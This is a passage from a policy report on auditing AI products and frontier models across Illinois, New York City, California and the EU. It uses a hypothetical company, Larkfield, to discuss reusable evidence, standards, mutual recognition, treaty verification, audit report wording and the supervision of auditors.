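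In New York City, how the employer uses the assistant matters more than what Larkfield intended. If the recruiter interviewed only the ten people the assistant chose, Local Law 144 would probably apply to the employer. But an auditor would have little evidence to examine. The recruiter might have worded the request differently each time, deleted the chats and never recorded applicants' sex or race. Larkfield might also have changed the model between vacancies.

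Medical-device law gives much more weight to the maker's intended purpose. In the EU, that purpose depends mainly on the label, instructions, advertising and clinical documentation. If Larkfield described the assistant as a writing aid, it would probably not be a medical device, even if thousands of people asked it about chest pain. A notice saying "not medical advice" would help Larkfield much less if its advertisements showed the assistant diagnosing people. A doctor who consults the assistant remains responsible for the treatment, but no notified body or FDA reviewer has checked the assistant's answers.

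Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A German employer that turned the chat assistant into a screening tool could therefore have to produce the technical documentation itself once those duties apply in December 2027. Larkfield would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system, for example with a sentence in its terms. The employer could then have to provide evidence that only Larkfield has.

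The employer's best options are to prohibit this use or make it auditable. To make it auditable, the employer could keep the instructions and model version constant, save every answer, and invite applicants to state their sex and race. Larkfield also has information that the employer lacks. If a random sample of 1,000 business conversations contained 80 in which someone ranked job applicants, Larkfield could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen this use. A sensible rule would then require Larkfield either to block the use or to give deployers the evidence they need for an audit.

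### Which evidence can serve more than one field

Auditors in different fields can share evidence about a model as long as its weights haven't changed. Suppose four audits of products built on the same model would take 300 hours each, including 100 hours on the model itself. If one team examined the model for all four, the total would fall from 1,200 hours to 900. Each audit would still need its own 200 hours, because the people affected, the likely harms and the legally acceptable evidence differ between fields.

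Confidentiality can also prevent reuse of audit evidence. A bank's validator may have excellent evidence about Larkfield's model but no right to show it to a hospital. Larkfield could avoid this by commissioning the shared part itself and letting each customer's auditor read the full report, including the methods and failures. Those auditors would still need to confirm that the customer's product used the same version of the model and judge whether the tests were relevant to their field.

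| Evidence about the underlying model | Can another field reuse it? | What an auditor must gather anew |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | yes, until the weights change | fingerprints of each product's instructions, filters and settings |
| Records of training and data sources | yes, for the same version | whether the data suits the patients, applicants, borrowers or roads concerned |
| Security of the weights | yes, if the same company stores them in the same way | security of each deployer's own copies and customer data |
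| Dangerous abilities with safeguards off | mostly, for the same version | what each product can do with its own tools and safeguards |
| General bias tests | only as a warning of where to look | selection rates for real job applicants; approvals and pricing for borrowers and policyholders |
| Scores on medical questions | only to rule out weak models | clinical evidence from the intended users and patients |
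| Accuracy at recognising images | only to rule out weak models | tests with the actual camera, on the relevant patients or roads |
| Past failures and incidents | yes, as ideas for new tests | each product's own complaints, injuries, losses or crashes after release |

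## Using one audit in several jurisdictions

Larkfield sells both its products in Illinois, New York City and Germany, and would rather pay for one audit than three. How much of one audit it can reuse depends on how the rules in those places differ.

Some jurisdictions require the same thing in different words. The Illinois Act closely follows California's and New York State's laws in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks once whether Larkfield followed its frontier AI framework will have most of the evidence needed for all three states.

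Other rules differ in strictness. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. If Larkfield reports every incident within 72 hours, it meets both deadlines, so an auditor only has to check the shorter one. But sometimes neither rule is stricter in every case. Suppose one jurisdiction allowed a gap of at most two percentage points between men's and women's interview rates, and another required the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. A tool that interviews 6% of men and 4.5% of women meets the two-point limit but fails the 80% rule, because the ratio is 0.75. A tool that interviews 60% of men and 50% of women fails the two-point limit but meets the 80% rule, because the gap is 10 points and the ratio is about 0.83. If the auditor reports both rates instead of just "pass" or "fail", each regulator can apply its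 own rule.

Rules conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking another. New York City's bias audit uses data on applicants' race, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. Larkfield can mostly avoid this conflict by using American applicants' data for the American audit. The EU's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also widened an exception so that both providers and deployers of AI may process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Conflicts are harder to avoid over something Larkfield has only one of, such as its audit file. If one government demanded the file and another forbade Larkfield to send it abroad, a better test would not solve the problem.

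### What Larkfield's auditors can share

Suppose Larkfield has crossed the revenue and computing thresholds in the Illinois Act. Its main duties, and those of the employers that use its CV tool, would then look like this:

| Subject | Illinois | New York City | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the CV tool | employers may not use AI that discriminates; no audit | yearly outside audit of selection rates by sex and race | from December 2027, Larkfield must check its data for bias and document the checks |
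| Notice to applicants | employer must give notice | employer must give at least ten business days' notice | from December 2027, employer must inform applicants |
| Health assistant, if it is a medical device | federal rules | federal rules | approval by a notified body for most diagnostic software |
| Catastrophic risk from the model | published framework, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | published framework under state law, no audit | testing and risk reduction under EU law; outside testing under a voluntary code |

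Some evidence is useful in all three places, and some in only one:

| Evidence | Where it is useful | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the model's weights | all three | each product's instructions and settings need their own |
| Records of which versions ran, and when | all three | must cover the period that each rule concerns |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Illinois and Germany | the two laws define the risks differently |
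| Matched CVs in English | Illinois and New York City | the city normally requires data on real applicants |
| Selection rates for New York applicants | New York City | other employers may have different applicants and settings |
| Tests in German | Germany | safeguards may work differently in English |

Each jurisdiction needs its own legal conclusion, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose an employer's records show that the CV tool selects women at 75% of the rate for men. New York City sets no minimum ratio, so publishing the audited figure is enough to meet the audit duty there. In Illinois, the figure could help an applicant show that the employer discriminated. In Germany, from December 2027, an auditor would also check whether Larkfield had looked for the problem, recorded it and tried to correct it. A sensible audit would produce one shared file of evidence and three short legal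 opinions, each by someone who knows the local law.

### Common standards

Governments can make more evidence reusable by adopting the same standards. The best-known one for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which a company controls its work on AI. Outside certifiers check companies against this standard, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their staff must know about AI. If certifiers in Chicago and Berlin both follow ISO/IEC 42006, customers have some reason to trust their certificates equally.

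However, a management-system certificate is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Suppose Larkfield aims to keep the CV tool's gap between men and women below ten percentage points. Every quarter it measures a gap of eight points, and managers discuss the result. A certifier could reasonably conclude that the management system works, even though the tool's gap is four times what a two-point limit would allow. Such certificates typically last three years, with a shorter check each year, so a company that releases a new version every quarter could release about twelve under one certificate. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products.

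Certifying a product is a different job with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* summarises a European technical report that considers how certifiers could apply that standard to high-risk AI and identifies gaps in existing schemes.

The EU decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for its AI Act because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality-management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities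 must treat it as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026. Other standards are further behind. CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft on risk management for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A draft on cybersecurity went out for comment the same month, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. If Larkfield follows EN 18286, it gains the presumption for its quality management but not for the accuracy of its CV tool or the quality of its training data.

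The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters to auditors because a standard may settle questions that legislators left open, such as how accurate a hiring tool has to be.

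### Mappings between frameworks

When two places use different standards, a mapping can show which requirements correspond. In 2023, for example, the US standards institute NIST and Singapore's digital regulator published a mapping between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and process checks. Each European standard that the Commission cites for the AI Act has an annex linking its clauses to the Act's requirements. An auditor can rely on that annex more than on a consultancy's mapping, because the Commission has checked the standard against the law.

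Many mappings only show that two requirements concern the same topic. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI affects people, and New York City requires selection rates by sex and race. A mapping might link the two under "fairness", but a company could meet the ISO requirement without calculating a selection rate. A more useful mapping would show whether one requirement fully covers the other and, if not, what it leaves out and which evidence would fill the gap.

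Errors also build up when an auditor combines mappings. Suppose Larkfield's certificate covers 40 of the 50 requirements in an American framework, and 40 of that framework's requirements correspond to 40 of the 50 in a Singaporean one. Although each mapping covers 80%, the certificate could cover only 30 of the 50 Singaporean requirements, or 60%, because the ten American requirements it misses may all be among the 40 that correspond.

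### Accreditation and mutual recognition

A German customer may have no idea whether a laboratory in Illinois is any good. International accreditation networks address this problem in three steps:

1. An accreditation body in each country examines the country's laboratories and certifiers.
2. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies examine that accreditation body.
3. Bodies that pass sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.

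Two networks built this system, ILAC for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers. A customer can trust a laboratory's competence without visiting it if the arrangement between accreditation bodies covers the kind of test the laboratory ran. But that arrangement doesn't oblige a government to accept the result.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, governments accept assessments done in each other's countries. In the traditional form, a laboratory in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules. Governments with very similar rules may go further and let one certificate serve both markets. The EU and Switzerland have long accepted a single certificate for many products, but recognition for medical devices lapsed in 2021 during a wider political dispute. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same obligations as those from any other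 country outside the EU (Chambers and Partners, 2026).

On 2 March 2026 the EU and Switzerland signed an update covering twenty product sectors, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), but it will take effect only with a broader package of agreements. A company that relies on recognition therefore risks losing access to a market even if its product and auditor stay the same.

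The AI Act provides for similar agreements. The rule in the European Commission's *Article 39* lets an assessment body from outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An introductory passage of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements. Without one, an American laboratory can still test Larkfield's health assistant, but it can't issue the European certificate.

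Regulators can also share an audit and still make their own decisions. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one auditor examines a manufacturer's quality management for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditor checks compliance with a common standard and each country's additional requirements, and each regulator then decides what to do with the report. This is probably a better model for AI than full mutual recognition, because governments disagree more about AI rules than about what counts as a competent audit.

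### The Illinois clause and federal pre-emption

The Illinois Act allows a large developer to follow a federal rule in place of the state's own, but only if the state's emergency management agency has designated that rule. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, a federal law, regulation or guidance document must meet three main conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter.
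- It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
- It requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter.

A developer that wants to use the federal rule has to tell the agency. The developer then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and any breach of the federal rule is also a breach of the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore fine a developer for breaking federal guidance, even if the guidance has no penalties of its own.

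The condition on audits prevents a weak federal disclosure rule from replacing the Illinois audit. It also requires the federal audit to check whether a developer has reported its incidents, which the Illinois audit doesn't do. No federal rule qualifies yet, because none requires such audits. If one did, the agency would have to decide what "substantially equivalent" means, and a developer might argue that an audit every two years was close enough to a yearly one.

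The Illinois clause covers only federal rules. If New York State required a stricter audit, Larkfield could reuse the evidence but would still need to satisfy Illinois separately. Under the EU's rule on foreign assessors, the EU can accept an American auditor, but that auditor must still apply EU law. The closest European equivalent to the Illinois clause is in the Digital Omnibus, which allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for some products if another EU product law protects people at least as well. Neither Illinois nor the EU accepts compliance with another country's rules in place of its own.

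Congress could make the Illinois clause irrelevant by pre-empting (overriding) state law. Suppose Congress required large developers to publish a framework but not to hire an auditor. That law alone would not meet the Illinois conditions, so Larkfield would still need its yearly audit. If Congress also barred states from regulating frontier models, Larkfield would no longer need the audit, and no federal requirement would replace it.

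Such proposals have met strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would also have overridden some state laws. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Governor Pritzker argued when he signed the Illinois Act that states had to act because Congress and the president had been unwilling to.

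Only Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, so duplicate audits are still mostly hypothetical. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different laws, which would be a serious burden. However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the laws of Illinois, California and New York as an emerging national framework. If more states require audits, Congress could reduce duplication without abolishing audits by requiring every state to accept one sufficiently demanding report. Illinois's Act already prevents duplication within the state by barring cities from regulating frontier models.

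### Rules in twenty middle powers

Most governments have to regulate AI models built by companies in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK. These jurisdictions influence AI policy but have no developer of the most advanced models.

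Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked at four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original documents, recorded where a full search found nothing, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

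The study found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 jurisdictions. Ninety involved self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Only six were binding. According to the detailed findings, two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, but according to the summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The summary is closer to the truth, because the Korean provision only requires companies to try to obtain certification. The study also lists evaluation provisions for Taiwan in one place and none in another, so its exact counts need some caution.

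The most important finding for auditors is that governments rarely say what counts as passing. The documents name sixteen kinds of check, from safety testing to certification, but most set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Larkfield could therefore use one set of safety tests to answer many governments' requests, but if a government later set a threshold, the tests might turn out to have measured the wrong thing. Governments would find it easier to agree on measures now than to reconcile twenty sets of thresholds later.

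Governments that call for independent checks often borrow them from finance or data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Japan's government procurement rules require checks before a generative AI system goes into service and again after a major model update, but they apply only to suppliers that sell to the state.

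Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If the British institute found a dangerous flaw in Larkfield's model, it could warn other governments but not order Larkfield to fix the flaw. A foreign regulator with enforcement powers could use the British evidence if the institute was free to share it.

Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing predictions about whether European requirements will spread. One is that companies will sell the same model everywhere but produce the full European paperwork only for Europe. The other is that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both could be right. Larkfield's users in Illinois would benefit from a safer model, but an auditor there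 might never receive the documents from Germany needed to confirm the improvement.

The study covers twenty deliberately chosen jurisdictions, so its percentages don't describe countries in general. Its categories come partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU appears to cover the subject most completely. It examines what the documents require, not whether anyone complies.

### Obstacles to sharing an audit

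Secrecy can prevent reuse even when two governments want the same evidence. The Illinois Act lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. If a German regulator asked a question six months later, the auditor might have no records left to consult. Larkfield could keep a complete evidence file on its premises, record the file's cryptographic hash so that any change could be detected, and agree in the contract which regulators may read it. A company may also hesitate to give unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers to a government that might have to release them under public-records laws, though Illinois exempts both from its freedom-of-information law.

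Export controls can restrict who carries out an audit. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. A foreign auditor might therefore need a licence to read some technical files, even in Larkfield's office. Controls on hardware can also hinder audits. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, where auditors could struggle to run their own copy of a large model.

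Rules on personal data can prevent auditors from moving evidence between countries. EU law allows companies to send applicants' data abroad only under certain conditions, and China requires a security review for some exports of data. Auditors can often avoid moving the data by running the same program in each country and sharing only the totals. If the CV tool selected 90 of 300 women in one country and 60 of 100 in another, the auditors could calculate an overall rate of 150 ÷ 400, or 37.5%, without exchanging any CVs. They should still report the separate rates of 30% and 60%, because an overall rate can hide differences between countries.

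Governments may also suspect a foreign auditor of spying, or of favouring companies from its own country. A joint team can reduce both concerns. Each government could choose some of the tests, watch the other's staff run the rest, and repeat a random sample. Government institutes from several countries already test models together, but only by agreement and mostly among friendly states.

### Verification between rival states

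A treaty between rivals would need stronger checks, because a government might help its own companies cheat. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, gives auditors little to check compliance against. Schwab and colleagues found that it covers AI systems in general and contains no duties specific to general-purpose models.

Baker and colleagues consider how states could verify an agreement on the largest AI projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. For example, two states might agree not to deploy powerful new models widely until the models had passed tests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

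1. Did each state's declared computing work really produce the models and outputs it says it did?
2. Do those models pass the agreed tests?
3. Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
4. Does the state have any hidden data centres?

Ordinary company audits concentrate on the declared models, but a rival state would worry at least as much about undeclared ones. From a review of earlier work and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check:

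| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep a record of what they run, for confidential analysis | a state may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | devices that both sides have inspected compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | inspectors estimate how much computing took place, and rerun parts of the declared work | the technology still has unsolved problems |
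| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | some people lie well |
| Intelligence | states use spies and intercepted communications | other states can't easily check the evidence |

The methods based on people could give some assurance fairly soon. The technical ones need much more research before they could stop a determined state, because even a small measurement error can hide a large project. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the sensors can't account for 15% of its computing, which is equivalent to 1,500 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that share could carry out about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. This is almost half the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic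 risk.

Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could also expose secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring equipment. They suggest limiting inspections to the largest projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also point out that states could verify compliance with a rule perfectly and still be unsafe if the rule was badly chosen. For example, a model might score below the agreed limit on a weapons test because the test left out the kind of help an attacker would need.

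Companies and government institutes could try these methods long before any treaty. In a trial between allies, one team could hide a training run in a data centre and another could try to find it with sensors, records and interviews. The inspectors would learn how large a run they could miss, and a failure would do much less harm than one discovered when two rivals already depended on the system.

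## Reporting the result and supervising the auditors

An employer considering buying Larkfield's CV tool will read at most a few pages by the auditor, and often just a line in a brochure that Larkfield "passed an independent audit". From that line, the employer can't tell which product the auditor examined, when, or against which rule. A usable report includes these details and is precise enough for another auditor to repeat the work.

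| Item | Example for the CV tool | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | version 4.2, with fingerprints of the weights, instructions, filters and settings | Larkfield applies the result to version 4.3 |
| Criterion | interview rates for matched men and women differ by at most two percentage points | readers can't tell what "fair" means |
| Access | server logs and four interviews; Larkfield refused one request | readers assume the auditor saw everything |
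| Methods | 4,000 pairs of matched CVs in English | nobody can repeat the test |
| Exclusions | race, age, recommended pay, CVs in German | readers assume the tool passed on these too |
| Findings | the measured gap as well as "pass" or "fail" | a regulator with a different limit can't use the result |
| Confidence | the margin of error, and what the auditor took on trust | a lucky result looks like a precise one |
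| End of validity | a date, and the changes that end it sooner | an old result stays in the brochure for years |

California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to report most of what the table lists, but according to the final text on CalMatters, it doesn't require a version number or an end date. It also requires advice on how the company could reasonably fix each deficiency, which the table leaves out.

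A 95% confidence interval allows for chance in the choice of CVs, but not for the possibility that Larkfield tampered with its logs. The report therefore has to state separately what the auditor took on trust.

### Two sample conclusions

Suppose the auditor tests 4,000 matched pairs, the tool decides differently for 10% of them, and its interview rate for women is 0.6 points lower than for men. The margin of error is about one point. A clean conclusion could read:

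> We examined version 4.2 of Larkfield's CV tool as it ran for customers in Illinois and New York City from 1 to 19 March 2027. It met the criterion that interview rates for men and women with matched CVs differ by at most two percentage points. In 4,000 pairs of English CVs, the rate for women was 0.6 points lower (95% confidence interval: 1.6 points lower to 0.4 points higher). The server logs show that every customer received this version. We relied on Larkfield's statement that the logs were complete. We did not examine race, age, recommended pay, CVs in other languages or any employer's actual hiring. This conclusion expires on 19 March 2028, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model, instructions, filters or settings.

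An employer who uses version 4.2 in English can conclude that the tool itself treats men and women with matched CVs nearly alike, but not that it treats older applicants fairly or that using it satisfies New York City's audit law.

Now suppose Larkfield runs a special build for one large customer and won't let the auditor examine it. The auditor could keep most of the text but qualify it:

> The tool met the criterion, except for one build on which we express no opinion. Larkfield runs this special build for one customer, and it handled 12% of applications in the period. Larkfield refused our request to examine it.

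Employers with the standard version can rely on this as much as on the clean conclusion. People who applied to the large customer learn nothing about how the tool treated them. Readers can also use the 12% figure to work out how much the missing evidence matters. If the standard version's gap is 0.6 points, the special build's gap would have to exceed about 12 points for the average across all applications to exceed two.

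If the standard version had failed, with a measured gap of four points, a qualified conclusion would be too lenient. The auditor should then report that the tool did not meet the criterion, which accountants call an adverse opinion. If Larkfield had refused all access to the logs, the auditor might have had to decline to give any opinion.

If the measured gap were 1.4 points, the interval would run from 0.4 to 2.4 and the auditor could not conclude either way. The auditor should report this or plan a new test with about 10,700 pairs, which would reduce the margin to 0.6 points.

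### Redactions and advertising

Larkfield can reasonably remove the large customer's name from the published report. But if it removed the whole sentence about the special build, a qualified conclusion would look unqualified. A contract can prevent this by barring redaction of the criterion, the exclusions and the conclusion. The auditor should also say publicly whether the hidden material would change a reader's opinion, as METR was partly able to do at Anthropic. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would have evaluators judge publicly whether a developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered.

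SB 813 requires designated verification organisations to describe and justify any redactions in the yearly reports they write about themselves, and to keep the full text for five years, according to GovBuddy's copy of the statute. The rule covers only those reports, but it would also work well for audit reports.

Larkfield could also leave the report intact but advertise its tool as "independently audited for fairness", even though the audit covered only one kind of fairness, in one language, for one version of the tool. An auditor can require by contract that any advertisement name the criterion, version and date and link to the report, and can reserve the right to correct misleading claims publicly. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the auditee, but nobody has to publish it, so a job applicant may have no way to check the advertisement. Under a version of AB 2023, a California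 bill on companion chatbots, audit reports on child safety would have gone to the Attorney General within 90 days, according to CalMatters.

State recognition of auditors may make the problem worse, because a customer could easily take the registration of an auditor as state approval of the tool. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to display their registration number in all advertisements for covered audits, but the statement that registration is not an endorsement by California is required only on the state agency's website. Printing that statement next to the number would cost almost nothing. SB 813 also states that it does not amount to state endorsement of any AI system, yet a supporter quoted in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* said the bill "gives the public a way to trust AI".

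### When to audit again

A conclusion about March 2027 can remain true of that month but becomes less useful as the product changes. If Larkfield releases a version every quarter, a yearly audit of the current version would examine one version in four. A fixed date still makes sense for parts of the company that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. The draft of the Great American AI Act that two members of Congress published in June 2026 would have required verification of large developers twice a year, while Illinois requires a yearly audit.

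For the product itself, the trigger should be a change in any of the fingerprinted parts, even a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions. The auditor could suspend the conclusion when a fingerprint changes and restore it when the new version passes, ideally before customers get it. The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. Rerunning the 4,000 pairs means processing 8,000 applications, which would cost $160 at two cents each.

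| Change or event | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New instructions, filters or settings | rerun the automated tests |
| New model weights | rerun them with fresh questions, and repeat tests of dangerous abilities |
| New use, language or kind of input | write new criteria and tests |
| Serious incident or pattern of complaints | re-examine the criterion concerned, and find out why the audit missed the fault |
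| New law or official guidance | check whether the old criterion still fits |
| None of these for a year | re-examine records, controls and staff |

The first draft of SB 813 that offered legal immunity would have made each certifier specify in advance which technical changes required a new certificate. The rule is useful even without the immunity, because Larkfield would otherwise argue after every release that the change was too small to require one.

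Small changes add up, so the auditor should compare each version with the criterion and not just with the version before it. If the gap starts at 0.6 points and each of four updates adds 0.4, it reaches 2.2 points and exceeds the limit, although no single update looks alarming.

Incidents are harder to use as a trigger, because the company usually hears of them first. The contract should require Larkfield to tell the auditor about complaints, lawsuits and serious errors within a few days, and should let customers report them to the auditor directly. Incidents at other companies that use the same model matter too.

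Brundage and colleagues include continuous monitoring in their proposal for auditing frontier developers. For the CV tool, the auditor's software could check fingerprints constantly and send 100 matched pairs a day. It would detect a changed fingerprint at once, but 100 pairs have a margin of error of about six points, and reducing that to one point would take 4,000 pairs, or 40 days. Automated checks also can't detect that staff have started ignoring the person who approves releases, so they are best used to decide when human auditors should return.

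If Larkfield is later found to have faked its logs, the auditor has to withdraw its conclusion retroactively, rather than just let it expire, and tell everyone who relied on it. A public page that lists each conclusion as current, suspended, ended or withdrawn would make that possible.

### California's registry and designation

Employers can't easily judge whether an auditor did good work, so auditors need supervision too. Supervisors can act before an audit, by accrediting, registering or licensing the auditor, or afterwards, by inspecting the work, removing the auditor from the market or making it pay for harm. California's Government Operations Agency will register auditors under AB 1405 and designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) under SB 813.

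| Question | Registration, AB 1405 | Designation, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it? | anyone who offers or conducts a covered audit, from 2029 | only auditors who want the title |
| What must the auditor submit? | services, certifications, operating procedure, the basis for any claims of accuracy | qualifications, proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods |
| Does the state judge competence first? | the Act requires no such check | yes, against criteria due by 2028 |
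| What must the auditor report later? | material changes, within 90 days | methods, funding and governance, every year |
| What can end it? | any violation of the Act | the state must consider bad work, misstatements, conflicts, poor records, doubtful integrity and lapses in cybersecurity |

Registration under AB 1405 is much weaker than a licence. An auditor must assign a team that collectively has the necessary skills, but it doesn't have to prove this before it registers. Registration still has some value, because customers can see which laws an auditor audits against and which standards it applies, anyone can report misconduct, and the auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for ten years.

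That last duty may conflict with how frontier developers like to work. If Larkfield restricted notes and copies during a covered audit, as the Illinois Act allows, the auditor might have to keep its evidence in a sealed file on Larkfield's premises.

Supervision under AB 1405 relies on complaints. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of a violation, but the Act doesn't require it to inspect finished audits. Larkfield would have little reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and job applicants may never see the report. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and found very few violations. The auditor's staff are most likely to know if it invented a result, and the clause protecting them if they report it may turn out to be the Act's most important.

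The agency must give an auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before removing it from the registry. The Act itself sets no fines. For accountants, the agency must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. An earlier version of AB 1405 expressly banned knowing misrepresentations in audit reports. The final text omits this express ban, but its duty of objectivity and general fraud law would cover most such misrepresentations.

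The yearly reports under SB 813 also leave out the most useful numbers. An IVO must summarise its methods and any changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report how many systems it passed or how many of those later caused harm. If one IVO passed 95% of the hiring tools it examined and the others passed 70%, the state would have a good reason to investigate, though the difference might only mean that its clients had better tools.

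Supervision also costs money. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California's Senate Appropriations Committee. If 100 registered auditors covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might leave the market. The Act only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state could charge less and cover the rest from taxes.

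### Are the standards too immature?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in 2025 as premature. With TechCA, a technology trade group, it argued that the state was imposing audits before there were agreed standards or enough qualified auditors, and that expensive, inconsistent audits would damage trust in AI and in auditing. In testimony reported by Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, the Chamber's Laura Bennett said that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". BSA (2025), which represents business software companies, said that the bill would pre-empt work on global standards.

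The Board of Accountancy raised different concerns, predicting large differences in cost, two regulators supervising the same people, and confusion over who may perform the audits and how.

Part of the Chamber's objection doesn't apply to AB 1405, because the bill doesn't require any company to have an audit. The California State Assembly's 2025 analysis responded to the claim that there were too few auditors by saying that many firms already existed, largely because of New York City's hiring law, and named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. Professional bodies had also begun to certify individuals. New York's experience shows that a law can create a market for audits, but it also supports the Chamber, because some auditors there used made-up scores. The number of firms therefore doesn't prove that their work is good.

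Supervision is one way to make an immature field mature. In a letter quoted in the Assembly's analysis of SB 813, the Chamber and its allies said they first wanted to see independent auditors bound by clear standards, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. An industry is unlikely to produce all of that while auditors don't have to register or answer for bad work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, also concludes that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation system.

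Legislators accepted some of the criticism. They postponed compulsory registration from 2027 to 2029 and required auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". In response to the Board of Accountancy, they let accountants follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. After the Chamber objected that no seven people could write standards for every use of AI, legislators dropped the commission that SB 813 would have created and required working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

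The delay is useful only if somebody writes the standards in the meantime. Otherwise, an auditor in 2029 could follow the law using whatever methods it chose, and two registered auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same CV tool. The state could start with the questions that are easiest to agree on, such as how to test matched CVs and how to report missing data, and leave the adequacy of frontier AI frameworks until later.

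### An auditor of auditors

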